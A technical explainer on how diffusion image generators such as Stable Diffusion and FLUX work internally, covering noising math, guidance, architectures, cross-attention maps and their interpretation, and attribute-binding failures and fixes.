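# Internal features and circuits of diffusion image generators

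## How a diffusion image generator works and how its parts are tested

A diffusion image generator makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually to fit a written prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are the best-known openly released examples. At every step, the same neural network, called the denoising network, takes in the current noisy image and estimates the noise in it. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until the estimates are good. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, researchers have to find out by measurement and experiment how the word "dog" ends up as a dog in the left half of the picture.

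The study of a model's internal features and circuits is called mechanistic interpretability. Most of its tools come from research on language models, and several need to be reworked before they can be used on images.

### From noise to picture

Training begins by ruining pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later systems adapted. Take a training image $x_0$, draw a block of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

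$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000 in their experiments, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a fixed schedule, so the image is almost intact at $t=1$ and almost gone at $t=1000$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$. Its loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, averaged over images, noise draws and timesteps, where $\theta$ denotes the weights.

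Since $x_t$ is a known mixture, an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture. Rearranging the formula gives the clean prediction:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimizing the error in the predicted noise also minimizes the error in this estimate of the clean image. At any timestep, the two errors differ only by the factor $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This factor is large when noise dominates (about 10 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$), so clean predictions from the first steps look smeared. Researchers studying the internals can still turn these predictions into pictures to see how much of the composition is already there.

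To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise, forms a clean prediction, puts back slightly less noise than before, and repeats. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave a version with no fresh randomness along the way:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Ho and colleagues' sampler goes through all 1,000 steps and adds new noise at each one. The deterministic sampler can skip timesteps, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. It also suits experiments because the same starting noise and prompt give the same picture. If a researcher changes one activation (a value computed inside the network) and the picture changes, the change to the activation caused it. Here and in most of the literature, "early" steps are the noisy ones at the start of sampling, when $t$ is largest.

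Stable Diffusion does all its noising and denoising on compressed images, called latents, rather than on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced a separate autoencoder for this, with an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that restores it. A 256 × 256 color image becomes a latent of 32 × 32 positions with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer values. The decoder runs once, after denoising ends.

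Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called rectified flow. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) mix image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and train the network to output the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The predicted clean image is then $z_t - t\,v$. They note that at pure noise the best possible prediction requires only the mean of the data, and that prediction is harder at intermediate noise levels.

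### Guidance, with numbers

A network that merely receives the prompt as an extra input tends to follow it loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition $c$ with an empty "null" token at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the sampler runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference:

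$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Many papers write the same formula as the unprompted prediction plus $s$ times the difference, where $s = 1+w$, so $s=1$ means no guidance. A quoted "guidance scale" is usually $s$.

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.5 at a timestep where $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}=0.6$, and the network predicts noise of 0.30 without the prompt and 0.20 with it. At a guidance scale of $s = 7.5$, the guided prediction is 0.30 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.45. The clean prediction is 0.40 without the prompt, 0.475 with it, and 0.9625 after guidance, so guidance increases the prompt's effect on the clean prediction from 0.075 to 0.5625.

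Guidance can also amplify the effect of an intervention. If a researcher alters an activation only in the prompted run and this shifts the run's output by some amount, the guided prediction shifts by $s$ times that amount. If the outputs of both runs shift equally, the guided prediction shifts by the same amount as they do. For this reason alone, two papers can report very different strengths for the same edit. Ho and Salimans also found that guidance improves individual images but reduces their variety.

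### The U-Net

Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL denoise with a U-Net. Its first half, the down path, alternates convolutions (layers that compute each position from its near neighbors) with steps that halve the width and height. In Stable Diffusion 1, a 64 × 64 latent shrinks to 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and then 8 × 8, while the vector at each position grows longer. The 8 × 8 stage is the bottleneck, where each position covers a large part of the picture. The up path then repeatedly doubles the width and height until they return to 64 × 64. At each size, skip connections carry activations directly from the down path to the up path, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the bottleneck.

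Text enters through transformer blocks placed between the convolutions. Each block has a self-attention layer, in which image positions exchange information, and a cross-attention layer, in which each position gives a weight to every prompt token and takes in the weighted mixture of their vectors, leaving the text vectors unchanged. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists one transformer block at each of four feature-map sizes for the older models, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes attention at only three sizes in the original Stable Diffusion. The SDXL model has three sizes, with no transformer blocks at the largest, 2 at the middle one and 10 at the smallest. The released code is the best guide for matching a layer name in a paper to a place in the network.

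### Diffusion transformers

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced the U-Net with a plain stack of transformer blocks, called DiT. The first layer cuts the latent into patches and turns each into a vector, or token. With 2 × 2 patches, for example, a 32 × 32 latent gives 256 tokens. Each block then computes an update for every token and adds it to the token's current vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. The largest DiT has 28 blocks and vectors of length 1,152. The number of tokens is the same in every block, so DiT has no bottleneck and no obvious place to start looking for features.

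The timestep reaches each block by modulation. A small network turns the timestep into scale, shift and gate values. The block applies the scale and shift to its normalized activations, and the gates multiply its updates before they are added to the residual stream. The gates are zero at the start of training, so each block initially leaves the residual stream unchanged. The DiT paper compared four designs, and this one gave the best images, with about 14% less computation than cross-attention. But DiT took only class labels, such as "malamute". Modulation applies the same function to every position, which suits a noise level or a label but makes it hard to specify a layout, such as a red ball to the left of a blue one.

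PixArt-α solved this by adding a cross-attention layer for text to the DiT blocks, next to self-attention. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes how PixArt-α also made the modulation more efficient by sharing it across blocks. As in the U-Net, image tokens take information from the text embeddings, which the blocks don't update.

Esser and colleagues argued that a fixed text representation is not ideal. In Stable Diffusion 3, they joined text and image tokens into one sequence, with separate weights for each, and let every token attend to all the others. With this method, called joint attention, the text vectors change from block to block, as the image vectors do. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading models now use this architecture, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image.

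Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024 without a technical report. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design from the public code. The first 19 blocks are double-stream blocks, in which text and image have separate weights and interact only in the attention step, as in Stable Diffusion 3. The next 38 are single-stream blocks, which process both kinds of token with the same weights and compute attention and the feedforward layer in parallel. Each token is a vector with 3,072 entries. A 1,024 × 1,024 image is represented by 4,096 image tokens, alongside up to 512 text tokens. The downloadable "dev" version was trained to imitate guided outputs and takes the guidance scale as an input, so it needs only one run per step.

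### What the text encoders deliver

A separate, frozen text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network receives instead of the text itself. One such encoder is part of OpenAI's CLIP, which trained a text encoder and an image encoder together on hundreds of millions of captioned images to place each caption near its image in a shared vector space. Another, Google's T5, was trained only on text. Its vectors represent long, complex sentences better than CLIP's, but its training didn't link them to what things look like.

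CLIP and T5 can both output one vector per token. CLIP can also output a single "pooled" vector for the whole prompt, but Esser and colleagues note that it keeps only coarse information. In Stable Diffusion, CLIP is limited to 77 tokens. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), PixArt and others avoided this limit by switching to a T5 encoder with 4.7 billion parameters.

| Model | Denoising network | Per-token text from | How the text enters |
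|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5 | U-Net, 860 million weights | CLIP | cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0/2.1 | U-Net, 865 million | OpenCLIP | cross-attention |
| SDXL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | two CLIP encoders, joined | cross-attention, plus a pooled vector |
| PixArt-α | transformer | T5 | cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | transformer, up to 8 billion | several encoders, including T5 | joint attention, plus a pooled vector |
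| FLUX.1 | transformer, 12 billion | T5 | joint attention, plus a pooled CLIP vector |

Text encoders mix context into every token's vector, so in "a black cat on a sofa", the vector at "cat" may already contain information about the cat's color and some about the sofa. It can therefore be misleading to treat that vector as representing only the word "cat".

### Features, directions and circuits

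The activation at one position is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person would name. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors that change one attribute of the picture when added to the activation, such as the age of a face or whether it is smiling. They can find a direction by any method, including comparing two sets of prompts.

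A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary that it learns. A feature is one entry in that dictionary, together with the inputs on which the entry is active. This makes a feature more specific than a direction, which need not come with a record of such inputs. Transcoders, which learn to stand in for a whole layer, also yield features. Steering means adding, scaling or removing a feature or direction during generation.

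A circuit is a set of such parts plus the connections through which they produce a behavior. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that finding the individual parts that matter does not identify the sub-graph that links them.

### Correlation, removal, production

Suppose someone suspects that a component of SDXL stands for snow.

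The easiest evidence to gather is that the component is active wherever snow appears. Attention maps, probes (simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations) and galleries of the images that most excite a unit all provide this kind of evidence. Lin and colleagues distinguish passive diagnostics like probing from methods that intervene. A correlation can show that information about snow is present at some place in the network, but the rest of the network may not use it from there. The component might instead track white surfaces or the word "winter".

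In an ablation test, the researcher removes the component's contribution and generates the image again from the same noise. If the snow disappears but the street and parked cars remain, the component was necessary for the snow in that picture. If the whole picture degrades, the test provides little evidence about snow specifically, so a fair experiment also removes other components of similar size for comparison. If the snow remains, the result is also ambiguous, because another component may supply the same information.

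The remaining test is to add the component while the prompt asks for a street in July, and see whether snow appears. If it does, the component is sufficient to produce snow, given everything else the network does. But a large enough vector drives activations far outside their usual range, and the resulting image may have little to do with how the network makes snow when the prompt asks for it. Causal tracing is a related but gentler test because it uses a state that the network itself computed. The researcher corrupts the prompt, restores one internal state from the intact run, and checks whether the right image returns.

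### Why pictures need their own methods

Researchers can often measure the effect of an intervention on a language model by comparing the probability of the correct next word before and after it. An image prompt such as "a dog in a park" has no single correct picture, so a person or another network has to judge the result.

Ho and colleagues use the same weights at every timestep, and the network receives the timestep only as an input. The same component could respond to layout at early steps and to fur at late ones, so a claim about it must state which steps it covers. A change made at an early step also affects every later step. Within each step, activations vary by position in the image. At the highest resolution inside Stable Diffusion 1's network, one layer holds 4,096 vectors, one for each position. Guidance runs the network twice per step, so generating a picture in 50 steps passes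 409,600 vectors through that layer. Researchers therefore have to specify the positions, the steps and which of the two runs they intervene on.

Researchers often judge the results with two automatic measures, CLIP similarity and FID. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that the CLIP encoders produce for an image and a text (or for two images), $u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. A higher score means a better match, though the useful range is narrow. Among ten training variants that Esser and colleagues compared on ImageNet, a standard image collection, scores ran only from 0.236 to 0.256. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. The variant with the highest CLIP score had an FID of 80, while the best FID was 44. Podell and colleagues found that neither measure reflected SDXL's advantage over its predecessors,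 although people picked one of the two SDXL versions about 85% of the time. Scoring images with CLIP is also partly circular, since CLIP encodes the prompts for several of these generators.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), despite its name, measures the distance between two images, which is zero when they are identical. It feeds both images to a pretrained image-recognition network, takes the squared differences between their normalized activations at each position in several layers, and adds them up using weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. An edit meant to remove snow should lower the image's CLIP similarity to "snow" while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. However, LPIPS does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, and it increases even if a dog only moves sideways.

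All of these experiments require the model's activations, which researchers can record only if they have its weights. Anyone can download and modify FLUX.1 "dev" and "schnell", but FLUX.1 "pro" is available only through a paid interface that returns just images. Podell and colleagues released SDXL's weights partly because closed models make it hard to assess biases and limitations from outside. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that the big companies have since shared fewer details of their image generators. Outside researchers have learned about the internals of image generators from open models, and they cannot check whether their findings hold for closed ones.

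## Attention maps between prompt words and image regions

The weights in a U-Net's cross-attention layer form a table with a row for every image position and a column for every prompt token. The attention map for "dog" is the "dog" column laid over the picture as a heat map, and its brightest area usually covers the dog. Making the map takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes the weights, but the map is easy to overinterpret.

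### One image position and three tokens

Cross-attention uses three learned linear projections. One turns the activation at each image position into a query. The other two turn each token's text embedding into a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

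where $d$ is the length of a query. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so the weights at any one position are positive and add up to one.

If an image position's scores for the three words in the prompt "dog in snow" are 2, 0 and 0 after division by $\sqrt d$, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output at that position is then $0.79\,v_{\text{dog}} + 0.11\,v_{\text{in}} + 0.11\,v_{\text{snow}}$. Because the weights determine where a token's content goes and the values determine what that content is, replacing "dog" with "cat" while holding the weights fixed changes the first term to $0.79\,v_{\text{cat}}$.

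Since every row adds up to one, each image position always puts weight on text tokens. Some of it goes to the end-of-text marker and the padding that fills out short prompts. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) describes these tokens as an attention sink and reports that in SDXL the prompt's own tokens hold only 77% to 80% of each position's weight. In joint attention, some of the weight goes to image tokens too. A map also omits the value vectors, so a large weight on a short vector can change the picture less than a small weight on a long one.

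Each layer runs several copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own projections. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, so 50 steps of generation produce 6,400 maps for every word, not counting the unprompted run.

### Prompt-to-Prompt: reusing the weights

Changing one word of a prompt often changes the whole picture, even from the same starting noise. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) describe a way to avoid this that also serves as an experiment on attention. They used Imagen, a Google model that also denoises with a U-Net. Their method runs the original and edited prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step, it replaces the edited run's attention weights with those from the original run but keeps the edited run's values.

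When Hertz and colleagues changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" and reused the original attention weights, the cake kept its layout and the lemons in the top left corner became pumpkins. Without the reused weights, the same noise and edited prompt gave a cake with a completely different geometry. Only the weights differed between the two runs, so reusing them must have preserved the layout. In another test, they reused only the map for "butterfly", and the butterfly stayed while its surroundings changed. Their evidence is example pictures, which show that the effect exists but not how reliable it is.

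One of the method's three kinds of edit is a word swap, such as changing "a big red bicycle" to "a big red car". The method reuses the original prompt's attention maps up to a chosen step, then switches to the new prompt's maps. When Hertz and colleagues reused the original maps at every step, the prompt for a car produced a bicycle, because the maps also impose the original object's shape. Reusing them only in the early steps is enough to preserve the composition.

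To add a phrase, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river", the method reuses the maps only for the words that both prompts share. The new words keep the weights that the second run computes for them.

Reweighting multiplies one word's map by a number $c$ between −2 and 2 and leaves the other maps unchanged. With $c = 2$, the weight on "dog" in the example above would rise from 0.79 to 1.57, and the row would no longer add up to one. Doubling the word's value vector would have the same effect. Hertz and colleagues used reweighting like a slider, for instance to vary the amount of snow on a "snowy mountain".

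A word's attention map carries some information about what the word is, as well as where it applies in the image. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to guess a word from its attention map alone. With ten animals to choose from, the classifiers were right 93% to 98% of the time for the five animals the paper lists. For five colors in the prompt "a … car", accuracy was 76% to 93%. The classifiers could have recognized animals by their outlines, but that wouldn't explain the results for colors. The attention weights depend on the token's key, so they carry traces of the word itself. Classifiers could even identify some of the colors from the map for "car", with 80% accuracy for orange but only 16% for yellow. This is consistent with how the text encoder mixes context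 into every token's vector.

These traces can spoil an edit. When Liu and colleagues replaced the cross-attention maps in all layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a dog did not turn fully into a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral. They got better results by replacing only the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14. These maps record how image positions attend to one another, and copying them kept the original shapes while letting the new words take effect. Reusing cross-attention maps is therefore one way to preserve a layout, but the layout does not depend on them alone.

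### Adding up the maps: DAAM

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM) in *What the DAAM* to get one map per word instead of thousands. DAAM enlarges every head's map to the size of the final image by bicubic interpolation, because the deeper layers have coarser grids. It then sums the maps over all heads, layers and steps. Keeping only the pixels whose total is at least a set fraction of the map's maximum gives a region with a sharp edge.

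Tang and colleagues tested these regions against hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With the cutoff at 40% of the maximum, DAAM scored 64.8 out of 100 on common object types in images from realistic captions. Marking the whole image as the object scored 20.4. The better of two segmentation systems trained without labels scored 35.8, though DAAM had the advantage of using the prompt, which neither system received. Systems trained on labeled outlines reached about 80. DAAM's score dropped only slightly, to 60.8, when the team swapped nouns between captions to make implausible scenes.

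Words such as "running" have no outline to draw, so for other parts of speech Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well each map fitted its word. Three raters judged each of 2,800 word-prompt pairs. The maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues concede that these ratings show only that a map is plausible, because the map for "quickly" might have fitted "running" just as well.

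Summing over steps also hides how the maps change. According to *D-Fusion* (2025), the maps locate objects poorly at early steps and precisely at middle steps, then shift to details such as a cat's face. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) measured a similar progression from coarse to fine patterns. For this reason, Xiao and Legrady built a viewer that shows the maps step by step in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026). Tang and colleagues found, however, that every step and layer helped in outlining objects.

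### Overlapping words

Tang and colleagues then used DAAM to compare the maps of grammatically related words, in 1,000 captions. All figures are percentages.

| Pair (first word, second word) | First map inside second | Second map inside first | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| Object, its verb | 75.6 | 46.3 | 55.4 |
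| Adjective, its noun | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
| Two words for the same thing | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

The maps of even unrelated words overlap by almost half, so overlap is weak evidence that two words are linked. Differences in how far each map extends beyond the other are more informative. A verb's map tends to extend beyond its object's map, which makes sense if "riding" covers both the rider and the horse. An adjective's map also extends beyond its noun's, which is harder to explain because the "red" in "red car" should apply only to the car.

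The team then froze all cross-attention maps, as in Prompt-to-Prompt, and changed only the shovel's adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". With "metallic" the shed turned gray, and with "wooden" it became wooden. Since the attention weights were fixed, the new content must have reached the shed through the values. This is one form of the binding problem, in which an attribute ends up on the wrong object.

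Similar nouns also interfere with each other. In 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", both objects appeared 52% of the time when they belonged to the same category and 61% of the time when they didn't. The average overlap between the two nouns' maps was 46.7 for similar pairs and 22.9 for the rest. Pairs with low overlap were drawn correctly more than 70% of the time, and pairs with high overlap at most 36%. These results don't establish that overlapping attention causes the failures, because the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" could also overlap as a result of the network having drawn only one animal for both to fall on.

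### Single heads

DAAM treats all heads alike. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, tested whether particular heads specialize. They chose 34 visual concepts, such as color, material and animals, and had a language model list ten words for each. Then they generated 2,100 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. At every step and in every head, they took one random word per concept, computed its key, and measured how strongly the image positions attended to it relative to the other 33. The concept whose word drew the most attention got one point for that head. After 105,000 rounds per head, each concept had a list of 128 scores, one per head, called its head relevance vector. The scores measure which concepts a head's queries match in general, because the words were not taken from the prompts.

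To test the scores, the team multiplied the maps of selected heads by −2 for the prompt's words, one head after another, and checked when the concept disappeared. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they altered the 11 heads most relevant to material. When they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had altered 71. CLIP similarity scores averaged over 30 to 150 images per point showed the same contrast for other concepts, as did tests on SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads. Multiplying by −2 is harsher than ablating a head, because the head then subtracts twice what it used to add. But both orders used the same factor, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

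The scores are also useful for steering. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when "lavender" clearly means the color. Park and colleagues amplified the word's map in the heads for color and reduced or reversed it in the heads for plants. Human raters found that the rate of misreadings fell from 63.0% to 15.9% over ten ambiguous prompts with ten starting noises each. *Patch Explorer* (2025) is an interactive tool that lets users edit individual heads, for example to give a horse a unicorn's horn.

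If heads specialize, averaging only the relevant ones should give better maps. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, using 100 animal pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 30 heads most relevant to animals gave an IoU of 0.777, compared with 0.754 for DAAM, which uses all heads, and 0.617 for the 30 least relevant heads. The gain over DAAM is fragile, because choosing 20 or 40 heads at the same cutoff gave 0.700 and 0.741, both worse than DAAM. The team also chose 30 by trying these numbers on the same pictures.

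Their best evidence that attention heads specialize is a single image, generated from the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", that shows both a rodent and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" covered only the rodent in the heads for animals and only the device in the heads for electronics. DAAM's average map covered both.

### What the values write

All of this work concerns the weights. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied the values. In each head, the value projection and the output projection after it combine into a single matrix $W_{OV}$, which maps a text embedding to what the head writes into the image's activations. It is the same at every step. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

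$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far the text embedding points along $u_i$ and writes that amount, multiplied by the strength $\sigma_i$, along the direction $v_i$. To find the parts that matter for a concept, Bae and colleagues compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged the token vectors of each prompt into $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{concept}}$, and scored every part by how much its output changed:

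$$\sigma_i\left(\langle \bar c_{\text{concept}}, u_i\rangle - \langle \bar c_{\text{base}}, u_i\rangle\right)$$

The parts with the largest changes, across all heads, span what they call the concept's subspace.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, deleting the top 15% to 20% of parts removed the concept, while deleting more than 30% could damage the whole picture. Generating images with only the selected parts switched on produced brushwork without a scene for Van Gogh, glowing outlines for neon light, and complete human figures for nudity. The nudity subspace therefore holds much more than one attribute. Related concepts, such as Van Gogh and Monet, shared parts.

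A fifth of all parts is a broad location, and it doesn't contain everything the model uses to generate nudity. On prompts designed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity, deleting the top 20% cut the share of images that a detector flagged from 98% to 41% in the hardest set and from 25% to 4% in the easiest. SLD-Strong, an existing method that steers generation away from such content, achieved lower rates on every set. The scoring also ignores the attention weights, so a part can rank high even if few image positions attend to the relevant word.

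### From "attends to" to "made"

A bright region in the map for "carrot" means the queries there match the key for "carrot" better than the other keys. The map alone does not show that the word produced what is in that region.

A word can have a clear attention map without being in the prompt, which is one reason to doubt that a map shows the word's influence on the image. *BiasMap* (2025) uses a technique called OVAM to compute maps for arbitrary words on an image generated from a different prompt. These maps can still mark regions related to the words.

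*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier, adding noise to an existing image and checking which prompt best helped the network predict that noise. One image showed a carrot and an eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot and another object", the attention map for "carrot" covered the carrot. With "a purple carrot and another object", it covered the eggplant instead. Attention also followed the prompted color in images with unnatural colors. This is probably because the text encoder had already mixed "purple" into the vector for "carrot", so the key matched purple things.

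Both objects were in the image from the start, so the word "carrot" created neither. The second map may show only that the network found the purple object, not that it mistook an eggplant for a carrot. Maps during generation could behave differently, because the text then helps create the regions that later attend to it. Fathi and colleagues found one hint that they don't. When the network redrew a scene with a table and a round clock from the prompt "a square table and another object", square shapes appeared on the clock and the table hardly changed.

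Attention maps do often accompany real effects on the image. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) describes adding a concept to the prompt partway through generation in SDXL. The concept's map tended to be clearer and more focused when the concept was added at a step where it usually still appeared in the image. This is again a correlation, and the comparison was by eye.

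A direct test is to delete the word and generate again from the same noise. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, do this one word at a time, then score each head by how much its distribution of weight over the tokens has shifted. But deleting a word can rearrange the entire picture, which is the problem Prompt-to-Prompt was designed to solve, and it also changes the vectors of other words through the text encoder. Setting one token's weights to zero in a chosen region, while holding all other weights and values fixed, would isolate that word's direct contribution there, but it would miss the word's earlier effect on the vectors of other words.

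## Binding attributes and spatial relations to the right object

Binding means matching each attribute to its object and each object to its place in a relation. The prompt "a red square above a blue circle" requires both, because the same words in a different order can describe a blue square above a red circle or a blue circle above a red square. A network that registered only which words occur could not distinguish these prompts.

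| Failure | What the image shows instead |
|---|---|
| Missing object | a red square alone |
| Swapped attribute | a blue square above a red circle |
| Leaked attribute | a red square above a red circle, or a red background |
| Wrong relation | a red square below or beside a blue circle |

*Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of attributes being swapped and leaking between objects. In the swap, "a golden car and a red watch" produces a red car and a golden watch. In the leak, "a golden ingot and fish" produces a golden ingot and a goldfish. A wrong color can also come from a strong prior, as when a prompt for a white stop sign produces a red one.

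These errors were common in early models. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, had people check images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from simple prompts, most of which named an animal and a colored object. The model put 59% of the attributes on the right object and 69% on something else, so it must have put at least 28% on both. It also left out 21% of the objects. *FOCUS* (2025), which covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, still lists leaked attributes, blended identities and missing subjects as typical failures.

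### Two explanations

One explanation is that the errors come from the attention maps. Words share a fixed total weight at each image position, so a word such as "circle" can get little weight at every position, and its object will then not appear. An attribute takes effect wherever its word has weight, so if the map for "red" covers both shapes, both turn red. If this explanation is right, correcting the maps should correct the picture without any change to the text embeddings.

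The rival explanation is that the errors come from the text encoder, which mixes context into every word's vector before the denoising network receives it. CLIP learned to match captions with images, a task that often requires only a list of the things mentioned. If the vector at "circle" contains "red" as well as "blue", or neither, the circle will get the wrong color even when the attention map selects exactly the right region. If this explanation is correct, changing the vectors should change the errors, even with the same attention layers.

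Both explanations can be true. The attention weights depend on keys computed from the text embeddings, so a muddled vector can also produce a muddled map. In the rusty-shovel experiment by Tang and colleagues, the shed changed color while all the maps stayed fixed, which suggests that some leaks come from the content of the vectors.

### Correcting the maps

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, set out to fix missing objects, which they call "catastrophic neglect". At each of the first 25 of 50 steps, their method averages Stable Diffusion's 16 × 16 attention maps, smooths them and finds the highest value in each object's map. The loss depends on the most neglected object:

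$$\mathcal L = \max_s\left(1 - \max_i A_s[i]\right), \qquad z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t}\mathcal L$$

Here $A_s[i]$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to object word $s$, and $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the change. The method shifts the latent $z_t$ in the direction that raises the weakest peak, rather than editing the maps directly, and then denoises as usual. In a study where 65 respondents compared it with three alternatives, it received 77% to 91% of the votes for the best match to the prompt.

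Colors improved too, although the loss covers only objects. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which has already added some information about "blue" to the vector for "cat". Their explanation of why this map-based method improves colors therefore depends on the encoder having bound the color correctly.

Rassin and colleagues addressed attributes directly with a method called SynGen. A grammar parser finds which adjective belongs to which noun. The loss then pulls the maps of each such pair together and pushes them away from the maps of unrelated words. The distance between two maps, each scaled to add up to one, is the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. As in Attend-and-Excite, the method changes only the latent, during the first 25 steps. Human raters found the following percentages:

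| Prompts | Method | Attributes on the right object | Attributes on something else | Missing objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59 | 69 | 21 |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 82 | 64 | 1 |
| | SynGen | 95 | 24 | 3 |
| Natural captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 53 | 27 | 37 |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 56 | 26 | 33 |
| | SynGen | 64 | 14 | 34 |

On simple prompts, strengthening attention to the weakest object nearly eliminated missing objects but hardly reduced misplaced attributes. Aligning the attention maps of grammatically linked words reduced both errors. On natural captions, a third of the objects were still missing with either method.

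These results support the attention explanation less than they seem to. A change to the latent affects every later activation, not just the attention maps, so a better picture doesn't prove that bad maps caused the original error. Rassin and colleagues themselves suspected that the failures start in CLIP. Trusca and colleagues tried a remedy for each possible cause. One blocks an adjective's attention outside the region of its noun, and the other encodes the prompt's phrases separately as well as together. Both reduced leaks, and both improved results when added to Attend-and-Excite or SynGen.

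None of these methods controls where objects go. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *CCG Diffusion*, added a loss for spatial relations. It computes the center of each noun's attention map, weighted by attention. For "a chicken on the top of a suitcase", let $d$ be how far the chicken's center lies above the suitcase's, and $e$ the horizontal distance between them. The main part of the loss is

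$$[m-d]_+ + [\,|e|-|d|\,]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term disappears once the vertical gap reaches a margin $m$, and the second once the gap is more vertical than horizontal. Another term penalizes overlap between the maps.

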